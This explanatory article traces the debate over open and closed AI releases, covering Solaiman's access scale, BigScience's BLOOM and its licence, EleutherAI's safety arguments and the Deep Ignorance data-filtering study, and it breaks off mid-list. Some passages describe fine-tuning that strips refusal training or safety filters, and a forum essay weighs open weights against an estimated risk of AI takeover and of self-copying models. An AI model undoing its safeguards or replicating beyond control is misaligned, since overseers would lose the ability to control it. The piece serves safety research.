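# Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the case against closed AI research

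## What an AI developer can release, and Solaiman's six levels of access

Hugging Face and EleutherAI are two of the best-known advocates of open AI research. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. EleutherAI is a small non-profit institute that builds and studies language models in public. Both argue that people outside the large laboratories need to see how AI systems work, and that secrecy at companies such as OpenAI and Google makes the systems less safe and their makers harder to hold to account. Critics usually reply that anyone can misuse what a laboratory publishes, and that the laboratory can't take it back.

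Much of the argument is about what a laboratory publishes. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word. To make one, a developer runs a large body of text, the *training data*, through a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts the numbers with a procedure that improves the predictions. Each number is a parameter, and a model's size is its number of parameters. The finished numbers are the model's *weights*, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The *training methods* are the architecture (the layout of the network) and the code, settings and procedures that produced the model. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest.

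Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, whatever else its developer holds back. A *fully open model* also comes with its training data, code and documentation. People call both "open source" despite this large difference. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. A developer can also keep all of these private and offer *API access*, which lets customers send requests to the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can limit and monitor use.

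### The two organisations

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models and 1 million datasets by December 2026, according to a company report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform would keep taking models from every builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA hardware to use it. This promise has not yet been tested, since the purchase is due to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). NVIDIA also has an interest in the dispute, because people who run their own models need chips.

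EleutherAI is tiny by comparison, with 15 staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. By EleutherAI's own account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. The group published a large collection of training text, the Pile, at the end of that year, then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model. The group became a non-profit in 2023. In its mission statement, it calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and objects to leaving decisions about it to the employees of a few companies. *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science"* (2022), the group's account of itself, describes a focus on AI risks from the start, and the group releases models largely so that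 safety researchers can study them.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The quarrel goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion.

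The discussion started at once. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the online magazine The Gradient asked OpenAI to release the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to settle the matter. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing up the hints.

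In May OpenAI adopted *staged release*, its term for publishing a model in steps, with time between them to study the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report for OpenAI by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), gives the dates and findings. OpenAI had released the version with 124 million parameters in February. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, and four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and detection. They found minimal evidence of misuse. The few people who discussed it online showed little technical skill, though OpenAI conceded that it could not see what governments or serious criminals were doing. So little evidence of misuse could equally mean that the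 delay worked or that there had been little risk.

Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that once OpenAI had described its methods and released a small version of GPT-2, keeping the rest secret would no longer work, because a motivated group could replicate the model. Students had already done so. A group at Brown University published its copy, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built another and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, which, like Hugging Face, became a champion of openness. Hugging Face had also been cautious about GPT-2. According to OpenAI's timeline for 2019, Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration built on GPT-2 but decided against releasing the large model.

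By the last stage, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 mainly to complete its test of staged release. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, the models were so large that few outsiders could afford to run them. Third, a company that runs the model itself can respond to misuse, whereas access to a published model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up. Only the third reason concerns safety. Unlike the temporary restrictions on GPT-2, those on GPT-3 were also part of a business selling access to the model. EleutherAI's founders opened their server in July 2020.

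### The six levels

Irene Solaiman is the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, which lists its authors by size of contribution. She later joined Hugging Face and became its head of global policy. Her best-known work on the subject, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with a scale of six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | An example from the paper |
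|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement that the system exists | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with pauses to look for harm | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
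| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, is also at the fully open end. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is the only level that describes a change in access over time. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. Solaiman handles this by classifying each system by how its developer first released it.

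At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses between *gated* access, where it decides who can use the system, and *public* access. Gating works tolerably on the developer's own servers, where it can revoke an account, but badly for downloads, because one approved user can pass the file to anybody. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion began with hosted access, and its makers planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Fully open systems have no gate by definition.

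More open release makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control. At the closed end, only the developer can study the system, and a few rich companies decide how it behaves and whose interests it serves. Users of the most open systems can remove safety filters, and nobody can monitor what they do. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came with a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone use the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Solaiman notes that such a licence is hard to enforce when people run the model at home. Restricting access doesn't guarantee control either, since attackers can sometimes exploit a system that only answers queries.

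Solaiman then placed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on the scale. The survey is not exhaustive and leaves out later tuned versions of each model. Releases tended to be open until GPT-2. After that, developers of language models restricted access more often, and the number of closed systems of all kinds rose sharply after 2021. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly toward the open end, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind had the largest number of closed systems. OpenAI restricted access without closing it altogether more often than any other company. The most open releases came from smaller organisations founded on the principle of openness.

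Since the biggest models also came from the biggest companies, the survey doesn't show whether caution about powerful systems or commercial interest kept them closed, and Solaiman allows for both. The pattern has since shifted, with large Chinese companies now routinely publishing weights. 凤凰网 reports that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek hold most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face. But in the ranking Mozilla cites from 1 September 2026, closed models still took the first four places and open models took the next four.

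### A published recipe without the weights

The scale measures how people can reach a model. A release has other parts, which Solaiman sorts into three groups:

- *The model itself*: the weights, and the ability to query, adapt or examine the model.
- *Components for risk analysis*: the training data, the results of the developer's own tests, and information about the workers who helped to tune the model.
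- *Components for replication*: a technical paper that details the training process, the training code, the settings, and the measurements logged during training.

The groups overlap. An exact copy, for instance, needs the original data as well as the code.

A laboratory that publishes its architecture and full training recipe, keeps its weights private, and sells use of the model through an API belongs at the API level. So does a competitor that sells the same kind of access but has published nothing about how it trained its model, although the laboratory gives far more help to anyone who wants to build a copy. If the laboratory offered no API, it would not properly fit any level, because "fully closed" requires every component to be out of reach, and anyone can read the recipe. A company that posts its weights but doesn't publish its methods counts as more open than the laboratory in either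 case, though it has revealed less about how to train a model.

GPT-2 was close to this case in February 2019. OpenAI had published the paper but withheld the full weights, the data and the training code, and students rebuilt the model within months.

Solaiman rates the replication components, which make up the recipe, as "high risk for misuse" because people can adapt them to harmful ends. If she is right, the laboratory in the example is taking a risk that its position on the scale does not show. The size of that risk depends on who can use the recipe. Anyone with the right hardware can run released weights, but using a recipe also requires gathering the data and paying for the training. Students could do this for GPT-2. Far fewer groups can do it for today's largest models, though they include rival companies and governments. The recipe is also a poor substitute for the weights for scrutiny,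 since an outside examiner can criticise the method but cannot look inside the model that customers are using.

Solaiman concedes that the scale "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components" in a release. Although Hugging Face funded the paper, Solaiman is cautious about openness, warning not only about concentrated power but also that an open process without ethical considerations can cause harm. The recommendations include filters, limits on use and thorough documentation, and Solaiman suggests that regulators could require audits of high-risk releases.

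### From availability to access

Two years later Solaiman revised the framework. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk to the safety organisation FAR.AI, Solaiman (2025) said she had not thought through how widely people would build small open-weight models into other products. Her larger point was that a model can be available without being accessible. The paper behind the talk, *Beyond Release* by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), has co-authors from EleutherAI and from the Center for AI Safety, a group known for its warnings about catastrophic risk. According to a note, the co-authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

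The paper divides practical access into three parts. *Resourcing* is the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a system. *Technical usability* covers interfaces, APIs, licences and the skill a user needs. *Utility* is whether the system does what a given user wants, for example in their language. Under each heading, the paper lists benefits and risks separately for the weights, code, training data and other components.

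The clearest figures are for resourcing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open-weight models in early 2025. Running it with its weights stored at reduced precision took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at the original precision with the longest inputs took twelve, or $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of a newer processor, which cost about $256,000 in total. Anyone may download these models, but hardly any individuals or university groups can afford the hardware to run them. Renting time from a hosting company is far cheaper. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of hosted output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.

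A model with closed weights can still be easy to use, as ChatGPT is for anyone who can type. In the talk, Solaiman pointed to the man who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She did not blame the model in particular; a text box makes AI easier for everyone to use, including attackers. Closed weights also do not guarantee that safeguards stay in place. Solaiman and colleagues note that when a developer lets customers train a model further through an API, that training can override its safety measures, sometimes unintentionally.

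This corrects the main weakness of the 2023 scale, which encourages readers to assume that a more open model reaches more people. The earlier paper mentioned only in passing that large models need expensive hardware. The revision also handles the laboratory with the published recipe better, because it considers, for each component, whether anyone can use it. Training code that depends on the company's private software libraries, for instance, is "largely unrunnable", so releasing it does little to help other scientists reproduce the work. A complete and well-documented recipe would help them more, but the revision repeats the 2023 warning that the details that let scientists reproduce a result also let malicious actors do so.

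Most entries in the revision pair a benefit with a risk that has the same cause, but the revision offers no way to add them up and leaves the weighing to developers and policymakers. The balance also changes over time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, 凤凰网 reports. By the 2025 paper's calculations, a model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 32 gigabytes of memory at reduced precision, which fits on a single H100 with room to spare. Hardware costs kept most researchers and most would-be abusers from using Llama 405B, but they stop very few of either from using a model of this size.

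## BLOOM: a large language model built in public

BigScience was a one-year research workshop that set out in May 2021 to build a language model as large as GPT-3 in public. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers started it after the state agency GENCI granted them time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The BigScience Workshop's paper *BLOOM* (2024) counts over 1,200 registered participants in 30 working groups, though only hundreds contributed directly to what the project released. An earlier version of the paper (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists EleutherAI's Stella Biderman among the major contributors. It also credits Irene Solaiman, who later placed the model at the fully open end of her scale, with work on its broader impacts.

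BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and its training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

### The data

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes how the workshop assembled its 1.6 terabytes of text. The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose the sources and guide the processing. Volunteers catalogued 252 sources at open events, and others proposed websites. This hand-picked text made up 62% of the corpus. It fell about a third short of what the computing budget called for, so the other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages.

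BigScience filtered spam and repetitive text out of OSCAR's web pages by scoring each page on measures such as repeated words and the share of common grammatical words, which is low on pages written to manipulate search rankings. Fluent speakers of each language set the cut-offs. The filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. The team then removed duplicated passages, which made up about a fifth of the data on average, and blanked out email addresses, phone numbers and similar personal details.

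BigScience published the processing tools, the cut-offs, a description of each source and part of the text. It also disclosed mistakes that a developer with private data would not have to reveal. For instance, a bug meant that the code from GitHub included only files under one family of licences, the GPL.

### The architecture

BigScience lacked the resources to try out designs at full size, so it compared them in models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. It measured how well each design handled tasks without further training. The kind of network GPT-3 uses, which predicts each token from the ones before it, did best on this measure.

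The team made two changes to the standard design. The first was to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts. BLOOM uses a method called ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the current position. This made training smoother and improved results. The second change added a step that rescales the numbers entering the network. It made a trial model with 104 billion parameters more stable, but it also made models slightly worse at new tasks. BigScience kept the step as a precaution but later acknowledged that it might have been unnecessary, because the final run used a number format less prone to overflow.

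BigScience published these experiments, including the ones that failed. It also warned that results from a model with 1.3 billion parameters may not hold at more than a hundred times the size.

### The training run and what it cost

BLOOM was far too big for one processor. The training code, which BigScience put on GitHub, ran several copies of the model on different slices of the data, divided each copy's layers among processors, and split the calculations within each layer. One or two processors failed in a typical week. The system saved its progress every three hours and had spare machines ready, so these failures caused little delay. InfoQ's *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM* reported that anyone could follow the run through public logs and a Twitter feed. The engineers also published a chronicle of every problem they met.

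BigScience also changed its plan while BLOOM was training, when other researchers published evidence that large models needed more text than developers had been giving them. It trained on 25 billion tokens a second time, for a total of 366 billion.

The run used 384 NVIDIA A100 processors (GPUs), and InfoQ puts its length at 117 days:

384 GPUs × 117 days × 24 hours = 1,078,272 GPU-hours

BigScience reports that BLOOM's final training run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on A100s. A single A100 would have needed about 124 years, and a university laboratory with one eight-GPU server more than 15. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that run alone would cost about $2.2 million. Although the training method was public, only companies, governments and groups with a grant of supercomputer time could realistically repeat it.

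The recipe still saved such groups a good deal of computing, because a group that copied the finished design could skip many of the trial runs. BigScience estimates that the final run caused only 37% of the carbon emissions from its computing on Jean Zay. The rest came from other work, such as trial runs and evaluation.

Anyone who downloaded the weights avoided the cost of training, but still needed eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the full model at normal speed. BigScience also released five smaller versions, the smallest with 560 million parameters.

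### How well BLOOM performed

BigScience worded its test questions before releasing BLOOM and did not tune the wording to the model, so the scores are close to what a new user would have got. It published the questions and built the testing software on a tool from EleutherAI.

BLOOM was respectable for 2022 but not among the leaders. On SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, it generally trailed Meta's OPT-175B when the models were given no worked example, and matched or beat it when they were given one. These scores are weak evidence about either model, because both were near chance on most of the tasks. On HELM, a broader set of English tests, BLOOM came tenth of 28 models. Its accuracy was roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind OPT-175B and OpenAI's newer InstructGPT. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B,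 with about a ninth as many parameters, solved 15.4%, and OpenAI's specialised Codex solved 28.8%.

Translation was a better test of what BigScience had set out to do. Given one example, BLOOM scored 37.4 from Swahili into English on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while M2M, a much smaller model built for translation, scored 30.4. But from Swahili into Yoruba, BLOOM scored 1.3, too low to be useful. BigScience had invited speakers to add their languages to ROOTS, but so little Yoruba text had been collected that the corpus contained less than 100 megabytes of it, compared with 485 gigabytes of English.

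### The Responsible AI License

BigScience released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, but wrote a new licence for the weights that limited how they could be used. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had already proposed putting such limits into AI licences to make responsible use "legally enforceable". Its first author, Danish Contractor, later helped design BigScience's version.

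Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain the choice in *Social Context of LLMs*. BigScience wanted outsiders to study the model, so it had to release the weights, but it didn't find every use acceptable. It first considered banning commercial use, but nobody could say exactly what counted as commercial, and whether a use makes money often has little to do with whether it hurts anyone. BigScience therefore decided to let anyone use the model, for profit or not, but to forbid particular uses.

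The licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces in full, lists thirteen:

- breaking any law
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others
- spreading personal information that could harm someone
- publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it
- defaming or harassing people
- impersonating people
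- fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- discriminating against people for their social behaviour or personality
- discriminating against people on legally protected grounds
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as its age or disability, in a way likely to cause harm
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
- generating information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime

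These are mostly the worries of people who study discrimination and abuse. The license covers weapons and cyberattacks only through its general ban on breaking the law. Some clauses are also very broad. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that Jernite opened on Hugging Face, a user raised "a serious concern" about the rule on labelling machine-written text, which applies "in any context", even to a single tweet.

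Anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must impose the same limits on the next user. Derived models include those trained to imitate BLOOM's output.

#### Is it open source?

BLOOM isn't open by the usual definition, because its licence forbids thirteen purposes and the first of the free-software movement's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose. BigScience called the model "open-access", but users kept asking whether it was open at all, so BigScience wrote a more general licence with "open" in its name, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. The Free Software Foundation nonetheless called such licences nonfree and unethical in April 2026, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported.

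A hospital or police force that wants to use a model for a worthwhile purpose has to work out whether a vague clause in its licence forbids it, and no court has settled what these clauses mean. Users don't face that question under an ordinary open-source licence. BigScience could fairly answer that it never promised freedom for every purpose, but that defence only works if the limits prevent some harm.

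#### Can anyone enforce it?

The licence reserves BigScience's right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise". BigScience cannot remotely restrict a file on somebody else's computer, so enforcement would have to come through the courts.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce such a licence. A licence permits the use of something the licensor owns, normally through copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright law largely does not protect weights, which are numbers produced by a procedure. If so, there may be nothing to license. A developer could try to enforce the licence as a contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and some American courts refuse to enforce contracts against copying material that copyright does not protect. As of late 2024, no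 developer had gone to court over its use terms, even against people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue websites over such images, but as a public prosecution of the harm rather than under the licence.

It isn't even clear who would sue. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines a company improving a BigScience model and a stranger using the company's version to harass somebody. The victim, BigScience and the company might each have a claim against the stranger, or none of them might.

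The limits also tend to disappear as models move into other software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. Where a model's licence restricted its use, the project kept a licence of that type in only 0.4% of cases. Some of these projects may have done nothing wrong, because a program that only calls a model doesn't necessarily redistribute it. But people who use these programs will rarely learn of the limits.

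Even supporters of these licences see the problem. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), which Contractor co-wrote, calls tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains a model, but not what its owner does with it.

The licence has the most force on the platforms that host models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, citing the licence of the project they were built on. A careful company may also avoid a forbidden use because its lawyers object. But neither removal from a platform nor legal advice stops a determined abuser who already has the model file.

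### Was BLOOM fully open?

BigScience published its methods almost completely and let anyone reuse the code. It published all the weights but limited their use. It made 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS (45%) available for download, and asked people who wanted them to commit to its ethical charter first.

BigScience says it held back the rest because some licences did not allow redistribution, some texts put people's privacy at risk, and some owners had agreed only to particular uses. It had asked certain providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to train on their text, which does not include permission to redistribute it. Researchers could search the whole corpus through online tools and apply to join projects that analysed it.

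Strictly speaking, BLOOM was not a fully open model, and nobody outside BigScience could reproduce it exactly from the public files. It was still far more open than most models described as open, because outsiders could see what the missing data was and how BigScience had processed it. The missing data is also a problem for the case for openness, because a laboratory can freely publish its own code and weights, but much of its training data belongs to, or describes, other people.

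### What later projects kept

Licences that limit how a model may be used spread quickly at first, helped by Stable Diffusion, but their share later fell. McDuff and colleagues cite a figure of over 20% of models around the end of 2023, but found 12.1% in May 2025, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The two counts may not be strictly comparable. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the use limits on its Dolma corpus, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that corpus under Apache 2.0.

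BigScience's way of working has had more lasting influence than its licence. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. Like BLOOM, it was trained on a public supercomputer with a deliberately multilingual corpus, but its corpus covers more than 1,000 languages. Its makers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and they published scripts for rebuilding the training data, which avoids some of the problems BigScience had redistributing other people's text.

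Hugging Face has continued to document model training in public, now through training guides. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025) explains how to divide a training run among many GPUs, with measurements from thousands of experiments. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) follows the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and describes a bug that forced the team to start again after a trillion tokens. The main run used 384 GPUs, as BLOOM's did, but they were newer and faster and ran for about 30 days, or some 276,000 GPU-hours. SmolLM3 trained on more than 3,500 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM. At the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the SmolLM3 run would cost about $550,000, a quarter of BLOOM's cost but still more than most university groups can spend on one experiment.

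## EleutherAI's argument that open models help safety research

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model, so EleutherAI releases its own for them to study. In 2021 people kept asking whether its attempt to replicate GPT-3 was safe. EleutherAI answered in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, whose main argument has three premises:

1. Some important safety research needs the weights of large models. This is especially true of *interpretability*, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in large models.
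2. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so researchers had a chance to study such models before more dangerous ones arrived.
3. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that a simple design worked if a developer made it big enough, and any well-funded group could then build one.

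EleutherAI concluded that releasing a model would add little danger and make a lot of safety research possible, so release was good on balance.

According to the post, EleutherAI would not release a model with, say, one quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. This size limit rules out almost nothing, since developers have made models far more capable than GPT-3 without coming near it. But the reason for the limit applies more broadly, to any model whose developer does not know what it can do.

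Many people worried that language models would flood the internet with disinformation. EleutherAI replied that troll farms were already cheap, and that companies could put a model behind a paid API and claim to have helped safety while giving up almost nothing. It compared language models to Photoshop, which made pictures easier to fake but was not banned. The comparison shows that disinformation is an older and wider problem, but language models could still make it worse.

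### Research that needs more than the weights

The best example of research that openness made possible is Pythia, a set of sixteen models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters that EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI gave every model its training data in the same order. It also published *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. Mozilla's *Stella Biderman*, a profile of EleutherAI's executive director, puts the number of checkpoints at over 140. Biderman said in a 2023 interview that outsiders could reproduce the training exactly, according to *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), a collection of quotations from her interviews.

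Language models usually differ in both size and training data, so when two of them behave differently, it is hard to tell why. With Pythia, researchers can compare models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. They can also use the checkpoints to find when an ability appeared, and the published data to see what the model had been trained on by then.

The Pythia team tested whether models answer questions better when the terms in the questions are common in the training text. It found no such link until about 65,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), a little under halfway through training. After that, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on common terms, while smaller ones mostly did not. The team needed the training text to count the terms, and weights saved during training to see when the link began.

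This supports the first premise but also shows that weights are often not enough. Most open-weight models come without their training data or checkpoints, so nobody could have done the same study on them.

Safety researchers may not need the largest models. The 2025 AI safety forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open weights speed up safety research. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely touched the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Another replied that people do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would move on to bigger ones. If the first reader is right, releasing small models gives researchers most of the benefit at less risk. The essay also concedes that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access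 to closed models. The first premise therefore supports giving researchers access, which a company could do without letting everyone download the model.

### What the GPT-3 paper gave away

EleutherAI had some evidence for its third premise. OpenAI had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone who copied its work. The post lists six other large models that companies and institutes had already built, and EleutherAI's volunteers were building one in their free time on donated computers. But the 99% figure is a guess, and it rests on another guess, that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do over 99% of the harm and could get the technology anyway. This is plausible for a government that runs disinformation campaigns, though much less so for a lone terrorist, who could download a model but never train one.

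If the premise is true, it also counts against publishing training methods. A laboratory that believes its paper will do 99% of the damage should think hard before publishing it. EleutherAI's argument supports releasing the weights of a model that others already know how to build, but it is no reason to publish a new method and is some reason to keep one private.

EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy moved in this direction when he started Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture keeps its research private by default and publishes models only case by case. In explaining this policy, it still defended EleutherAI's releases. It repeated that the danger of language models comes from knowing that they are possible and keep improving with scale, and that releasing weights helps safety research more than it speeds up AI. It added that EleutherAI had never had a policy of publishing everything.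 Conjecture differs in keeping each result private until someone makes a case for publishing it, which spares the company "retroactive damage control".

EleutherAI calls its way of working "science in the open", which means doing the research in public as well as publishing the results. In its 2022 account of itself, EleutherAI says that members plan and discuss nearly all their research on a chat server that anyone can join. They share failed experiments and half-formed ideas that would rarely reach a journal, and strangers offer advice. Some people with hardly any background in computer science were leading projects within weeks. BigScience, by comparison, used an invitation-only chat group.

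Working this way has drawbacks. Volunteers lose interest, and better-funded laboratories can take an idea and publish it first. EleutherAI also admits, under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public", that it weighs the risks of its major releases but can't do the same for every conversation, so it relies on members to be careful. This is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because if ideas are more dangerous than weights, EleutherAI is checking the less dangerous of the two.

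### How dangerous open models have become

The second premise was about GPT-3, and open models are now far more capable. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed open-weight models could "stand toe-to-toe with proprietary frontier ones" (Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models' usual lag behind closed ones at only several months. Anyone will therefore probably be able to download a model that matches today's best closed models before long.

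The forum essay tries to work out what that would cost. Its writer was responding to Anthropic's announcement in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The essay estimates that open-weight models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of that comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and the writer thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%":

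30,000,000 deaths × 0.1% = 30,000 expected deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID. The writer calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent would-be bioterrorists there are. One reader pointed out that terrorists already have many ways to do great damage and rarely try to do as much as they can.

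Despite this toll, the writer thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because of the risk that AI systems take over from humans, which the writer puts at about 30%. Including other causes, the writer expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion of the 8 billion now alive. Open weights would save 100,000 lives if they reduced that number by just one part in 16,000. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, the reduction would still only need to be one part in 160.

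With these numbers, almost any reduction in the risk of takeover outweighs the deaths from bioweapons, so the argument depends on whether open weights reduce that risk at all. The writer thinks they do, because they help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do. But they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which the writer considers probably harmful, and the essay doesn't try to show in detail which effect is larger.

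The writer therefore doesn't campaign for such releases, because that would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. The writer also advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against them. However, the writer would probably oppose open weights for a model that could speed up AI research by about half, or one that could copy itself and survive without human help. The writer also opposes releases that reveal important new training methods to competitors, for much the same reason Leahy gave for keeping research private.

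### Deep Ignorance

The essay recommends that developers who release powerful open-weight models at least remove dangerous virology from the training data. EleutherAI had already begun to test this idea with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes the results.

Developers usually make a model safe after its main training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can usually undo this with several hundred steps of further training (*fine-tuning*). O'Brien and colleagues tried *pretraining data filtering*, which removes chosen material before training begins. They reasoned that knowledge a model never learned would be harder to bring out.

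Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms common in texts about dangerous biology and cleared more than 90% of documents without further checks. In the second, a small language model classified the rest to determine which to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as a Pythia model of that size. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the specialised text used at the end of training.

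To measure dangerous knowledge without spreading it, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. A model can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side.

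On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of general knowledge outside biology. They also resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a company might do innocently, quickly undid the earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

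O'Brien and colleagues list some serious limits:

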